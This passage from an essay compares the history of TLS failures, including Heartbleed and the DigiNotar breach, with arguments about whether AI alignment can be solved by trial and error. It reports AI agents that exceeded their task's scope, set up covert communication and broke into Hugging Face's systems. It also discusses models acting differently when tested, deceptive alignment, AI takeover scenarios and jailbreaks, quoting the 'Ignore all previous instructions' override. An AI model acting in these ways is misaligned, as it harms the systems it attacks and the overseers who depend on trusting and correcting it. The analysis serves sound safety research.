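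Supporters of the hybrid want protection in case someone finds a weakness in ML-KEM, which is much newer than Diffie-Hellman. In 2026, Kobeissi presented a symbolic analysis of both options to the working group. It showed that the hybrid remains secure unless an attacker can break both components, and that breaking the key exchange undermines authentication as well as secrecy, which makes a second component more valuable.

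John Mattsson, another participant, accepted these results but objected to one conclusion. He argued that the hybrid is no more secure than ML-KEM alone against an attacker with a quantum computer, because the classical half is then assumed to be broken. Sardar replied that some people dispute whether a quantum computer would break every elliptic-curve key, though he took no position himself.

Mattsson's objection matters most for traffic that must stay secret after quantum computers arrive. The hybrid still has an advantage if someone finds a way to break ML-KEM with an ordinary computer before then. A correctly built hybrid should therefore be at least as secure as ML-KEM alone in both cases. Using ML-KEM alone makes the key exchange simpler, with less to compute and send. Mattsson himself wanted the working group to make the hybrid mandatory for all TLS software.

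Kobeissi's analysis could not show how likely either component is to fail, because a symbolic model doesn't test the mathematics behind them. The choice depends partly on how much people trust a new algorithm and how much overhead they will accept to protect against its failure.

By June 2026, the group had agreed to mark the hybrid as recommended and ML-KEM alone as not recommended in the official list of options. Rich Salz thought this already made the preference clear. Kobeissi and Sardar wanted the draft to state the preference in words and explain it, because someone who reads only "Y" or "N" in a table won't know the risk.

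The participants also disagreed about how the group had reached this point. Lee (2026), replying on the same mailing list, accused the chairs of declaring a consensus that didn't exist, and claimed that the group had been heading towards ML-KEM alone until outsiders protested. He also alleged, without giving evidence, that some supporters of ML-KEM alone were working to undermine global security. Another participant pointed out that every version of the draft, even before the group adopted it, had marked ML-KEM alone as not recommended. Sardar recalled that some people had asked for a written statement of preference, which the draft's authors had not added.

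Lee wanted the working group to require formal analysis before recommending anything. Sardar preferred to make the existing triage process work. He objected that he had to write a document just to argue that ML-KEM deserved a review, and then explain what the analysis would find before anyone had done it. He credited Kobeissi's work with helping to end months of argument and several formal appeals.

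The analysis also found that reusing a key share breaks forward secrecy, which is another reason the revised TLS 1.3 standard bans reuse.

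## What harm did the failures do, and could it be repaired?

The clearest evidence that attackers harmed TLS users comes from two incidents that did not involve a flaw in the protocol. Heartbleed, in 2014, was a bug in OpenSSL that let anyone read parts of a server's memory. In 2011, an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, forged certificates, and someone used one of them to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. There is much less evidence that anyone other than researchers used the attacks on the protocol.

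### Did anyone use the protocol attacks?

The best-documented uses of BEAST, CRIME, POODLE, FREAK, Logjam and DROWN are researchers' own demonstrations. It is uncertain whether criminals or governments used them too. A lack of known victims doesn't settle the question, because these attacks leave few traces:

| Attack | What it could leave behind |
|---|---|
| BEAST, CRIME | Hundreds or thousands of odd requests, all from the victim's own browser |
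| POODLE | About 255 failed SSL 3.0 connections for each character of a cookie |
| FREAK, Logjam | A request for an export cipher suite, if the server's operator records such details |
| DROWN | About 40,000 connections to an SSL 2.0 server, which may not be the website under attack |
| Breaking a shared 1024-bit prime | Nothing, if the attacker only listens |

Criminals probably had little reason to use most of these attacks, because a fake login page is a cheaper way to steal passwords.

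A government has more to gain from these attacks, especially from breaking a shared prime, which is also the hardest to detect. No one has proved that the NSA has done this.

"None found" is only informative if somebody has looked in places where an attack would have left traces. Researchers did this for Heartbleed.

### Heartbleed

Heartbeat is an optional TLS feature that lets one side check whether the other is still connected. One side sends a short text and states its length, and the other sends the same text back. The feature was meant for DTLS, and ordinary websites didn't need it. OpenSSL included it from version 1.0.1, released in March 2012.

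An attacker could send the single letter "A" but state that the text was 65,535 bytes long. OpenSSL didn't compare the stated length with the size of the message, so it copied 65,535 bytes from its memory, starting with the "A", and sent them back. The other 65,534 bytes were whatever the server had stored next to the message, which could include passwords, cookies or its private key.

The attacker couldn't choose which part of the memory to read, but could repeat the request as often as they liked. OpenSSL didn't log heartbeat messages, so operators had no record of these requests. The attacker needed only an internet connection to the server. The repair was a short check that discards any message whose stated length is too large.

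In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues reconstructed how the bug became public. Neel Mehta of Google found it on 21 March 2014, and Google patched its own servers that day. Google told OpenSSL's developers on 1 April. The security company Codenomicon found the bug independently on 2 April. OpenSSL's developers released a patch on 7 April, and news of the bug spread immediately.

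Cloudflare, Akamai and Facebook had advance warning, but Ubuntu, Cisco and Juniper did not, which delayed repairs for their customers. The bug had gone unreported for two years, and then two teams found it within two weeks. Someone else could have found it earlier and kept quiet.

Durumeric and colleagues looked for earlier attacks in stored traffic from three research networks and a decoy server on Amazon's cloud. They found no attempt to exploit the bug before 7 April. This is good evidence against widespread scanning in the periods they could check, but the recordings had large gaps. The decoy's recordings began in November 2013, and the only earlier ones covered February and March of 2012 and 2013. An attacker who targeted a few servers would probably not have appeared in them.

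The first attack on these networks came within 22 hours of disclosure. By the end of April, Durumeric and colleagues had counted 5,948 attempts from 692 machines. Two-thirds of the attempts came from a public service that tested servers for the bug, so the total overstates the number of criminal attempts. Seven attackers succeeded against 12 machines, not counting the decoy.

#### How many servers were exposed

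Durumeric and colleagues estimate that between 24% and 55% of the HTTPS sites among the million most popular websites were vulnerable when the flaw was disclosed. They had to estimate because many operators installed the patch before anyone could scan the whole internet.

The lower figure is the share of sites that ran affected server software and supported TLS 1.1 or 1.2, which OpenSSL had introduced in the same release as Heartbeat. The upper figure is the share that ran affected software and supported Heartbeat two days after disclosure, including sites that had already patched. At least 44 of the 100 most popular websites were vulnerable. Netcraft, an internet research company, found Heartbeat enabled on only 17.5% of SSL sites, presumably because its survey also covered less popular ones.

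The most popular websites reacted quickly. Only five of the top 100 were still vulnerable after 22 hours, and none of the top 500 were after two days. Among HTTPS sites in the top million, the vulnerable share fell from 11.5% after two days to 3.1% after eight weeks, but most of that decline came in the first two weeks.

Some machines were difficult or impossible to patch. On 24 April, 56% of the machines still vulnerable were embedded devices, such as printers, firewalls and security cameras. Durumeric and colleagues thought the administrators of many of these devices had no way to patch them at the time.

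They then tested whether a direct warning would prompt more operators to patch. They randomly divided the contacts for the remaining unpatched machines into two groups and emailed one group first. After eight days, 39.5% of that group had started patching, compared with 26.8% of the group not yet emailed. All 17 operators who answered a follow-up survey had already known about Heartbleed. Their most common explanations for not patching were that they had missed some machines or did not control them directly.

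#### Replacing the keys

Installing the patch stopped further leaks, but an attacker who already had the server's private key could still impersonate the server. The operator therefore also had to generate a new key, get a new certificate for it and ask the certificate authority to revoke the old one.

Only 10% of the popular sites that were still vulnerable two days after disclosure replaced their certificates within a month, although 73% of vulnerable machines were patched in that time. Of those that did, 14% reused the old key, which made the replacement useless.

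*Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, by Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues, reports a somewhat better result because the researchers also identified servers that had installed the patch in the first two days. Even so, after three weeks operators had not replaced 73% of the vulnerable certificates and had not revoked 87%. Fewer operators revoked certificates at weekends, which suggests the delays were human rather than technical. Some of the certificates that operators had replaced but not revoked would remain valid until 2020.

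Revoking a certificate often failed to protect users. A browser has to check whether a certificate has been revoked, and an attacker who controls the connection can block that check. Zhang and colleagues note that many browsers then accept the certificate. According to Netcraft's *Certificate revocation*, Chrome didn't check most certificates by default and relied on its own list of only the most important revocations.

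Revocation was also expensive. When Cloudflare revoked its customers' certificates, the list that browsers had to download from one authority grew from 2 KB to 4.7 MB. Cloudflare estimated that the extra traffic would cost about $400,000 a month.

#### Documented thefts

The best-documented theft was from the Canada Revenue Agency. Someone used Heartbleed to take the social insurance numbers of about 900 taxpayers over six hours, according to an agency statement quoted by VOA. FCW's *Heartbleed exploit a reality for Canadian agency* (2014) reports that police arrested a 19-year-old man in Ontario on 15 April, eight days after the bug became public.

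In a smaller theft, attackers used stolen login details to take 28 bitcoins, then worth about $6,500, from 12 customers of BTCJam, a Bitcoin service. The company reimbursed the customers.

By far the largest alleged theft involved Community Health Systems, an American hospital group that lost the personal data of about 4.5 million patients between April and June 2014. Kennedy (2014), in *CHS Hacked via Heartbleed Vulnerability*, wrote that the attackers used the bug to read login details from the memory of a Juniper network device. His evidence was an anonymous source close to the investigation.

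Finkle and Kurane (2014), in *hospital breach biggest yet to exploit Heartbleed bug*, reported for Reuters that Kennedy had several sources, but the account still relied on him to vouch for them. The hospital group had not said publicly how the attackers got in, and Palo Alto Networks' *Examining the CHS Breach and Heartbleed Exploitation* called for more facts. The theft is well established, but its connection to Heartbleed is less certain.

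These cases set a minimum for the harm. The Canadian agency noticed the theft, but other organisations may have missed thefts of their own, especially if the attacker read only a password or a key and used it elsewhere.

### DigiNotar

A browser normally accepts a certificate for any website from any authority it trusts. An intruder who could use DigiNotar's signing keys could therefore impersonate Google's website as easily as a small Dutch company's. TLS would work as designed, but the user's encrypted connection would be to the attacker.

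*Black Tulip*, the final report on the break-in by the Dutch security company Fox-IT (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), traced the intruder from DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June 2011 to the network that contained its certificate servers on 1 July. The intruder issued the first forged certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar had undergone an independent audit every year, according to *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

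The investigators identified 531 forged certificates, with names including Google, Facebook, Skype, the CIA and Microsoft's update service. They couldn't rule out more, because DigiNotar had kept its logs on servers that the intruder controlled, and the intruder had tampered with them.

DigiNotar's staff discovered the forged certificates on 19 July, when they repaired an automatic check that had stopped working. They revoked the ones they knew about and believed they had contained the problem, but they missed one that was valid for Google's websites, including Gmail.

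From 4 August, someone used this certificate to intercept the connections of large numbers of people in Iran. The attacker probably planted false entries in DNS servers, which translate website names into network addresses, so that people who typed a Google address reached a fraudulent site. Several traces led to internet addresses in Iran, but the published report doesn't name a culprit.

The number of victims can be roughly estimated because many browsers check with the certificate authority that a certificate is still valid. DigiNotar's server confirmed the forged Google certificate 654,313 times, to 298,140 internet addresses, about 95% of them in Iran. The number of people could be higher or lower, because several people can share an address, one person can use several addresses, and some old browsers don't make this check.

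The attacker could steal passwords, read stored emails and use a victim's email account to reset passwords for other services. Hoogstraaten and colleagues didn't have the data from Google that might have shown whether anyone used the stolen logins. If the attacker wanted to identify critics of the Iranian government, the consequences could have been much worse than a loss of privacy, but the investigation didn't establish this.

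The attack came to light because Google had added an extra check to Chrome for its own websites' certificates. The check blocked the forged certificate, which the standard checks would have accepted. On 28 August, a Gmail user in Iran posted Chrome's warning on a Google support forum, and DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day.

Investigators could no longer tell with certainty which DigiNotar certificates were genuine, so the safest response was to trust none of them. The Dutch government withdrew its trust on 3 September, and most browser makers did the same if they had not already. DigiNotar went bankrupt on 20 September. Dutch ministries, lawyers and notaries had relied on its certificates, and the disruption to public services was serious enough that IEEE Spectrum titled its report *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*.

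### What could be repaired

Nobody could undo the theft of personal information. The Canada Revenue Agency could warn the 900 people whose social insurance numbers were stolen, but it couldn't erase the thief's copies. A victim in Iran could change a password to keep the attacker out, but the attacker might already have copied years of email. Money was sometimes easier to restore, as it was for BTCJam's customers.

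The technology could be repaired. OpenSSL's developers fixed Heartbleed with one check, and browser makers could remove DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities. TLS 1.3 eventually removed the designs behind most of the protocol attacks. These repairs protected future connections on any machine that received them.

People could also still make repairs. After Heartbleed, programmers could write and distribute a patch, journalists could publicise it, and the Canadian police could investigate a theft. The Dutch government took operational control of DigiNotar, and a court wound up the company. The DigiNotar case came closest to damaging this ability to repair, because a victim in Iran may have faced an attacker beyond the reach of any court willing to help. Even so, engineers outside Iran could stop the attack for everyone whose browser received the change.

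Recorded traffic is harder to deal with because an attacker may be able to decrypt it years later. An attacker who recorded connections to a bank before 2014 and then stole its private key through Heartbleed could decrypt any that lacked forward secrecy, even if the bank later replaced the key. Only 44% of the connections that Durumeric and colleagues observed in May 2014 had forward secrecy, and Heartbleed didn't speed up adoption. A future quantum computer might also expose many recorded connections. New software can reduce how much vulnerable traffic people send in the future, but it can't protect what an attacker has already stored.

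### Six conditions for repair

The first condition was that **friendly researchers often found the flaw before attackers did**, or at least before attackers were known to have used it. This was true of the major protocol attacks and, as far as anyone can tell, of Heartbleed. It was not true at DigiNotar, where the intruder stayed ahead of the defenders throughout and the large-scale interception lasted more than three weeks before the public heard about it. The record also overstates researchers' success, because it omits flaws that attackers found and never disclosed.

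**People could observe the failure or demonstrate it.** Durumeric and colleagues could test a server for Heartbleed with a harmless message, so they could count the vulnerable machines and warn their operators, but nobody could test whether a particular server had already leaked its private key.

This uncertainty seems to have slowed the replacement of certificates. The 2008 bug in the Debian operating system's version of OpenSSL limited keys to a few hundred thousand possibilities, so every affected key was certainly unsafe. Operators patched Heartbleed faster than they had patched the Debian bug, but they replaced their certificates more slowly. Durumeric and colleagues suspect that some operators didn't replace theirs because the danger was less certain.

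**Repairs reached users through an update channel that the attacker did not control.** Someone who could read a server's memory couldn't stop OpenSSL's developers from publishing a patch or Google from updating Chrome. Certificate revocation was different, because an attacker intercepting the connection could also block the browser's check for whether a certificate had been revoked.

The forged certificates for Microsoft's update service pointed to a more serious danger, that an attacker might use the update channel to install malicious software on the computers that depended on it. A forged website certificate would not necessarily have been enough, because software updates usually carry a separate signature. For many printers and cameras, the problem was simpler because no update was available.

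**Operators often had an alternative to switch to.** They could replace a broken cipher with another, although moving from CBC mode to RC4 exchanged one weakness for a different one. Other certificate authorities could replace DigiNotar, but the change took time. The Dutch government announced on 3 September that it no longer trusted DigiNotar, but the last of the company's government certificates were not revoked until 28 September. The Dutch tax service continued to use some DigiNotar certificates after November, with additional security measures.

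Operators who wanted to avoid Heartbleed by switching off Heartbeat had a similar difficulty. OpenSSL had no setting for this, so they had to rebuild the software, which was probably more work than installing the patch.

**Losses were limited.** Most protocol attacks affected one person at a time. Heartbleed was far more dangerous, but it affected only software that used certain versions of OpenSSL. Other web servers, such as Microsoft's, used different code, so a single bug could not expose every server at once.

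Certificate authorities had no such protection, because the failure of one could endanger almost any website. The damage at DigiNotar was limited mainly by how the attacker chose to use the forged certificates and by Chrome's extra check. The losses were limited for society as a whole, but someone whose private emails reached a hostile government could have lost everything.

**There was enough time to act.** The IETF and software makers had years of warning about several protocol weaknesses, though they often wasted that time. Google had 17 days to protect its own servers before Heartbleed became public.

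Most operators learned about Heartbleed at the same time as the attackers. The *Statement from Interim Privacy Commissioner of Canada regarding Heartbleed* (2014) says that the Canada Revenue Agency reported a theft of its data to the commissioner on 11 April, four days after disclosure. OpenSSL's developers could not have told operators how to fix the bug without showing attackers how to find it. After disclosure, each server's safety depended on whether its operator patched it before an attacker exploited it.

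## Does the record support learning by trial and error in AI alignment?

The case for solving AI alignment by trial and error doesn't require every failure to be harmless. It holds that AI systems will go wrong in small ways before they can go wrong in large ones, and that developers can learn enough from the small failures to prevent the large ones. This depends on four claims:

1. **Weaker systems fail visibly.** Paul Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, argues that AI systems are unlikely to hide dangerous abilities until they are ready to use them, because developers constantly train them to do impressive things. Before any system can build molecular nanotechnology, people will have seen one do something slightly less impressive.
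2. **The failures teach.** Christiano, an alignment researcher, was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, a much more pessimistic writer on AI risk. He agrees with Yudkowsky that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, the first time a failure could not be undone. But he expects researchers to learn a lot from experiments and failures before then.
3. **The lessons carry over to stronger systems.** Boaz Barak (2025), in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, assumes that the most advanced AI systems will largely be scaled-up versions of current models, so that what developers learn now will still apply.
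4. **Repair keeps pace.** Nicholas Decker, in *AI Alignment is the Default* (2026), compares alignment to aviation safety. Engineers have no grand theory of why aeroplanes crash. If metal fatigue in an engine causes a crash, regulators require engine inspections, and people deal with the next problem when it appears.

The three writers disagree about how much this argument shows. Decker expects alignment to happen by default. Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, thinks AI safety will not be solved on its own, and Christiano thinks people may well build dangerous AI without having solved alignment. None of them discusses TLS, so its history is a test of their claims that they did not choose.

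### Visible failures

Most flaws in TLS were found only because researchers looked for them. If an attacker had used BEAST to steal a customer's cookie, the customer would not have noticed. Heartbleed was in OpenSSL for two years before anyone reported it. Nineteen years after Bleichenbacher published his attack, almost a third of the 100 most popular websites were still vulnerable to it, and their operators apparently didn't know.

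A weaker form of the claim still holds for TLS, because skilled researchers could safely demonstrate the failures by attacking their own test connections. Anyone who doubted the result could repeat the attack.

Some AI failures have been visible in this way. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and called this a "misalignment incident". The agents recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their task and continued anyway. The failure was serious but fell far short of catastrophe, as the optimists' argument predicts. But OpenAI missed an early warning. By METR's account, the company noticed unusual network traffic in June and shut it down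 without realising that some of the agents had found a way to communicate. In July, agents found a better way to communicate and used it to organise the attack.

The claim is also weaker for AI because a model may behave differently when it is being tested, whereas a TLS server with a padding flaw responds the same way to a researcher and a criminal. In an experiment Großmann cites, models refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks after researchers trained them on texts describing safety evaluations. This suggests that a model's knowledge of testing can make it look safer than it is. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues, 2025) compares this danger to malicious software that does nothing suspicious when it detects that it is running on an analyst's test machine.

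Christiano's argument about impressive abilities doesn't fully answer this. Training will tend to change a system that hides its abilities, because it gets low scores, but a system that performs well while hiding its aims gets high scores. Christiano accepts that, above some level of capability, systems with very different motives would all behave well in training to preserve their influence. He argues that researchers can study this kind of deception in advance. They may be able to, especially if early systems deceive people clumsily, but we can't judge how likely that is from the TLS record, because nobody who tested TLS had to worry that the protocol would recognise the test.

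### Learning from failures

The strongest support for the optimists in the history of TLS is that its designers learned from failures. In 1994 or 1995, Netscape needed encryption quickly, and one engineer designed and implemented SSL 2.0 in three months, according to Feisty Duck's *The Legend of Kipp Hickman*. Its descendant, TLS 1.3, has so far withstood eight years of scrutiny with only minor damage. The designers of TLS 1.3 removed RC4, compression, renegotiation and RSA key exchange because attacks had exposed their flaws. Some of this improvement was easy because SSL 2.0 was so weak, but nobody in 1995 could have listed everything to avoid.

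People could also respond to a failure without learning its lesson. *Security Mindset*, an essay by someone who has worked in computer security since 2000, gives an example from outside TLS. The author tested one organisation's website every year and reported the same flaw each time, which let an attacker insert a script into the site's pages. The organisation kept adding filters to block the examples in the latest report, when it needed to encode text before displaying it so that browsers would never run it as a script.

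The padding patches in TLS followed the same pattern, with programmers hiding one leak at a time while researchers found others.

But *Security Mindset* also notes that the software industry had to try many wrong solutions before it understood the right one. It recommends collecting examples of failure, even though a list of blocked attacks is a poor defence. The renegotiation and triple handshake attacks were useful examples because they showed that analysts had to study several handshakes together. The author doubts that alignment researchers will see enough real examples of each kind of failure to learn the same way.

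TLS's padding problems often persisted because people weren't persuaded to fix them, not because they didn't know how. Vaudenay had proposed a sound alternative in 2002, but people didn't adopt one until Lucky 13 and the attacks on RC4 persuaded them to.

AI developers often have no proven alternative to adopt. Williams-King and colleagues argue that developers are now patching their models much as programmers patched TLS. Developers train a language model on large amounts of text, then train it to refuse harmful requests. When users find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the refusals, developers train the model to resist them. For 22 months, users could override the developers' instructions to OpenAI's leading models with the words "Ignore all previous instructions". OpenAI introduced a defence in July 2024, but other jailbreaks still worked. GPT-4o refused to answer one question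 in either English or Japanese, but answered it when Williams-King and colleagues asked in Japanese and requested an answer in English.

Williams-King and colleagues recommend that developers stop patching models and design them for safety from the beginning. The TLS working group did something similar, but it already had authenticated encryption and ephemeral Diffie-Hellman to build on. Research on image classifiers shows what can happen without such components. Attackers can make a classifier mistake one object for another by changing an image too slightly for a person to notice. Williams-King and colleagues report that some 9,000 papers on these attacks had produced no satisfactory long-term defence. The failures were visible, harmless and easy to repeat, but researchers still did not learn how to prevent them.

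### From one version to the next

Experience with one version of TLS was a good guide to what to remove from the next, but a poorer guide to new features, which caused most of the problems researchers found in the drafts of TLS 1.3.

How far lessons carry over in AI therefore depends on how closely stronger systems will resemble current ones. Christiano expects developers to keep training their systems as capabilities gradually increase, so their methods won't have to work across a sudden jump from low to high intelligence. Barak assumes that future systems will resemble current ones, so he doubts that a safety method will work on later models if it shows no sign of working on today's.

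One of Decker's readers objects that similar training methods are not enough. When developers train a highly capable system to answer honestly, they can't tell whether they have changed its goals or only taught it what behaviour they expect. In the second case, the system may behave well while people can correct it and differently once they can't. A method could then pass every test on weaker systems and fail on a stronger one, even if they were all built the same way.

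The history of TLS has no equivalent of this. TLS 1.3 is more secure than SSL 2.0, but it is no more able to act on its own. Attackers became more capable over those years, while engineers could still take the protocol apart and inspect it. The record therefore shows that lessons can carry over between successive versions of a passive tool, which is a weaker conclusion than the optimists need.

### The pace of repair

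Barak uses aviation to make nearly the opposite point to Decker. Commercial aviation now has about one fatal accident per 16 million flights, but deaths per kilometre travelled took 50 years to fall by a factor of about 100. He thinks AI could advance in a decade as much as transport did between bicycles and spaceships. AI can also go wrong in far more ways than an aeroplane, so developers have no single measure, such as safe landings, to track.

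Barak's other example is MD5, the hash function that the SLOTH attack on TLS exploited. Researchers knew of weaknesses in it in 1996 and had practical attacks by 2004, yet many systems still used it in 2020. Change was similarly slow in the rest of the TLS record. For example, the IETF took 28 years to ban RSA key exchange in TLS 1.2.

AI developers may be able to fix problems faster than TLS developers could. Much of the delay in TLS came from having to keep millions of independently run browsers and servers compatible. A company that runs its own AI model can replace it for all its users at once, much as Cloudflare can now update the encryption on a large share of popular websites. AI systems may also help with the research. Christiano expects that, by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it will also greatly speed up alignment research. Better tools helped with TLS, where the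 Tamarin analysis of draft 21 took about half as much work as the simpler analysis of draft 10. Barak agrees that AI will speed up safety research but doubts there will be much time to use it. He expects companies to have already deployed powerful agents widely by the time an AI system can do expert research on its own.

A faster way to distribute repairs doesn't give anyone a reason to make them. Christiano thinks companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so commercial pressure won't force them to solve it in time. Something similar happened with TLS. SSL 2.0 was good enough for online shopping to begin, and most operators accepted RC4 until someone showed how to steal passwords encrypted with it.

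*What can we learn from insecure domains?* draws a more hopeful conclusion from similar facts. It points out that cryptocurrencies and ordinary computers are full of security holes, yet people use them every day without losing everything. The same was true of TLS for most of its history. But if a product works well enough despite its flaws, its makers have less reason to fix them.

### Whether redesign counts as iteration

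The biggest improvement in TLS came when the working group stopped patching and redesigned the protocol before release. This appears to count against Decker's view that "we patch little problems". Patches to CBC mode failed repeatedly for more than a decade, and removing the mode ended that series of attacks.

An optimist can reply that redesign is also a form of iteration. Earlier attacks guided the redesign, and the working group then wrote 28 drafts, each correcting problems found in the previous one. After trials failed because old network equipment blocked TLS 1.3, the group made it look like TLS 1.2 so that it could get through.

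This is a fair description of what happened, but "iteration" can mean learning from any failure, including one in a laboratory or a draft, or it can mean releasing a system to the public and repairing it afterwards. TLS 1.3 is excellent evidence for the value of learning from failures, but weak evidence for the value of repairing systems after release, because the working group adopted its new approach after two decades of disappointment with such repairs.

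Christiano's argument depends only on the broader meaning of "trial and error". The sources of feedback he lists are small-scale models of alignment failures, unmet standards for understanding what happens inside AI models, and unanswered theoretical questions. None of these requires a developer to release a dangerous system.

Decker's argument requires more than this, because he was arguing against *AI 2040*, a proposal to pause AI development at a high level of capability, research alignment and only then continue. He accepts that developers should test proactively and build in redundancy, but he doubts that researchers can discover anything deep without contact with the systems themselves. He writes, "You can't align code that hasn't been written."

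The history of TLS only partly supports learning by trial and error. Cremers and colleagues found their attack on client authentication in a feature that the working group was still considering, so nobody had to deploy it to learn that it was unsafe. They could do this because the proposal was precise enough to model. But only field trials could reveal which products would block the new version.

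One of Decker's readers also points out that *AI 2040* doesn't ask researchers to work without real systems. They would study the capable systems that existed at the time of the pause, which were trained with the same techniques developers would later use for more powerful ones. This is similar to the four years of work on TLS 1.3, when researchers analysed drafts and companies tried early versions.

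Decker's other objection is that a pause would let less careful companies catch up. This was a much smaller problem for the working group. Google's QUIC protocol put some pressure on the group, but browsers and servers needed a common standard, and they could keep using TLS 1.2 while they waited. Supporters of a pause in AI would have to get competing companies and governments to wait as well.

### Do security analogies fit machine learning?

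Some machine-learning researchers think that even careful comparisons with computer security are misleading. One of their reasons is that programs are brittle and trained models are not. Changing a single bit can make a program crash, but randomly deleting some of the billions of numbers, called weights, that make up a language model usually makes little difference.

They also argue that training has no adversary. Attackers study a security measure and adapt to it, so one that blocks 99% of new attacks may soon block almost none, whereas a training method that produces a model with good values 99% of the time doesn't get worse when people study it.

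Others think computer security and AI safety share an important difficulty. *AI safety mindset*, an article on the forum LessWrong, argues that computer security has to withstand intelligent attackers who look for any flaw, and that AI safety has to deal with systems that could be smarter than their designers and find unforeseen ways to pursue their objectives.

Whether the security analogy holds depends on the problem. When a criminal tries to jailbreak a chatbot, or hides instructions in a web page that an AI agent will read, the developer faces the same kind of opponent as the designers of TLS did, so the history of failed patches is directly relevant. When a developer is trying to give a model good values, there may not be anyone working against them. An adversary appears only if the training fails badly enough to produce a capable system with aims of its own. People who reject security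 analogies think this is unlikely, while those who accept them want to prepare for it.

Programs are more brittle than neural networks, but this difference doesn't clearly support optimism about trial and error in alignment. Because programs are exact, engineers could trace Heartbleed to one missing check, add it and confirm that the leak had stopped. A model that keeps working after random damage may also keep working with a serious flaw that nobody has noticed. When developers notice a flaw, they usually correct it with more training, which can change many weights without showing which of them caused the problem.

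It is also harder to tell when someone has broken an alignment method. *Show me what you've broken* proposes that people should demonstrate their competence in cryptography or alignment by exposing flaws in existing solutions. A reader replies that modern cryptography doesn't work this way, except perhaps in cipher design, and that the idea is debatable for alignment. TLS needed people to find attacks and people to write proofs, and both groups knew what counted as success. For example, an attack that stole a cookie had clearly worked. But when a user jailbreaks a chatbot, some researchers see proof that safety training can't work, while others see an ordinary defect.

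### The missing specification

Researchers could prove things about TLS 1.3 because the drafts specified how the protocol worked and which security properties it should have, such as keeping keys secret. There is no agreed equivalent for AI alignment.

Großmann identifies three obstacles. People disagree about what an AI system should be aligned with, since a person's instructions, intentions and interests can conflict, as can the values of different groups. Even if they agreed, their behaviour would be incomplete evidence of what they want. Their values also change, partly because of AI systems.

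He also warns against defining the target after seeing the results. Suppose an AI system had invented the transformer, the design behind current language models, in 2000. By the standards of the time, it would have been doing what people wanted. If transformers later caused severe harm, someone who judged only by results would have to call the original system misaligned. This is a serious problem for trial and error, because developers can't tell whether a repair has worked unless they can say in advance what counts as a failure.

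The TLS specification was also incomplete. Until attackers exploited the gaps, no standard required a renegotiated handshake to be linked to the previous one, or stated that a machine sharing a pre-shared key should never switch between client and server. These failures helped complete the specification, and the optimists could reasonably expect the same in AI. But people could easily agree that these results were wrong, since nobody thought the bank should have paid the attacker. They may disagree about whether an AI system's answer to a political or moral question is a failure.

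Großmann's mathematical objections are less convincing as a contrast with TLS. He cites proofs that checking an alignment property is NP-hard for some neural networks, so no known method is fast in every case, and undecidable for more general systems, so no program can always give the answer. He acknowledges that these are worst-case results. A similar limit applies to checking protocols with Tamarin, but researchers still used it to prove six of the eight handshake properties of TLS 1.3. The working group had helped by removing features to simplify the protocol. It is much less clear how to simplify a large trained model.

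Barak's proposal is one of several for a usable specification. He wants AI systems to follow detailed written rules, applying clear rules exactly and interpreting unclear ones in a way that a jury of ordinary people would find reasonable. This avoids needing a complete theory of human values. He acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to make systems comply reliably, or how to find contradictions in the rules automatically. Developers could test whether people find a decision reasonable, but they couldn't prove it the way they can prove that a key is secret.

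*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) takes an approach closer to the TLS proofs. It defines AI systems as algorithms and describes security games for them, along with the assumptions each level of security requires. The goals in these games are helpfulness and harmlessness, so a proof would be only as good as the definitions of those words. Williams-King and colleagues describe a related idea, in which an AI system supplies a proof that a proposed action is safe and a simple program checks the proof. They note that the most important theorems would be about things like human intentions, which are hard to express in mathematics.

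Even in cryptography, a precise specification covers only part of the system. Bruce Schneier, who in 1996 helped discover the flaw behind Logjam, argues that algorithms and protocols can be analysed precisely, but that the software, hardware and users around them add weaknesses (*The Intersection of Encryption and AI*, on his website, 2026). Most of an AI system's behaviour comes from its trained weights, for which nobody has written a specification.

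Großmann accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified goals under restricted conditions. One such goal might be limiting an agent to a list of approved actions. For such goals, developers could follow TLS 1.3 by stating the property, inviting researchers to break the design, and correcting it before release. For the broader goal of making an agent act as people intend, developers have to rely mainly on testing. But Großmann cites a proof that, in general, no finite number of tests can certify an alignment property for a system that may receive an unlimited range of inputs.

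## Did the record depend on recoverable failures, and would AI failures be recoverable?

The attacks on TLS never took away people's ability to repair it, so the protocol could fail repeatedly for two decades and still improve.

Pessimists about AI alignment argue that a single failure could end this process. A sufficiently capable system with aims of its own might kill or overpower the people who would correct it, or seize the computers they would need. Developers would have to get alignment right on the first critical try, after practising only on systems too weak to do such damage.

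### One chance at the whole problem

*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) compares artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than any person, to projects that nobody could repair after they failed. The essay, posted on 4 May 2026, begins with a Mars lander.

NASA's Viking 1 lander had been working on Mars for six years when its battery began to weaken. Its engineers could update its software by radio, and on 11 November 1982 they sent a change to how the battery discharged. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive anything, including a correction, and NASA never regained contact.

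The radio link made the lander easier to repair, but if a fault broke the link, the engineers could no longer reach the lander. Yudkowsky expects the same problem with plans to correct an AI system after its release, because they work only as long as the means of correction does.

His second example is Mars Observer, an $813 million probe that NASA launched in 1992. Its engineers knew the physics, had experience of earlier probes and could test equipment on Earth, but no test could fully reproduce 11 months without gravity. They lost contact three days before the probe was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the flight, collected in the pipes and exploded when the engine restarted.

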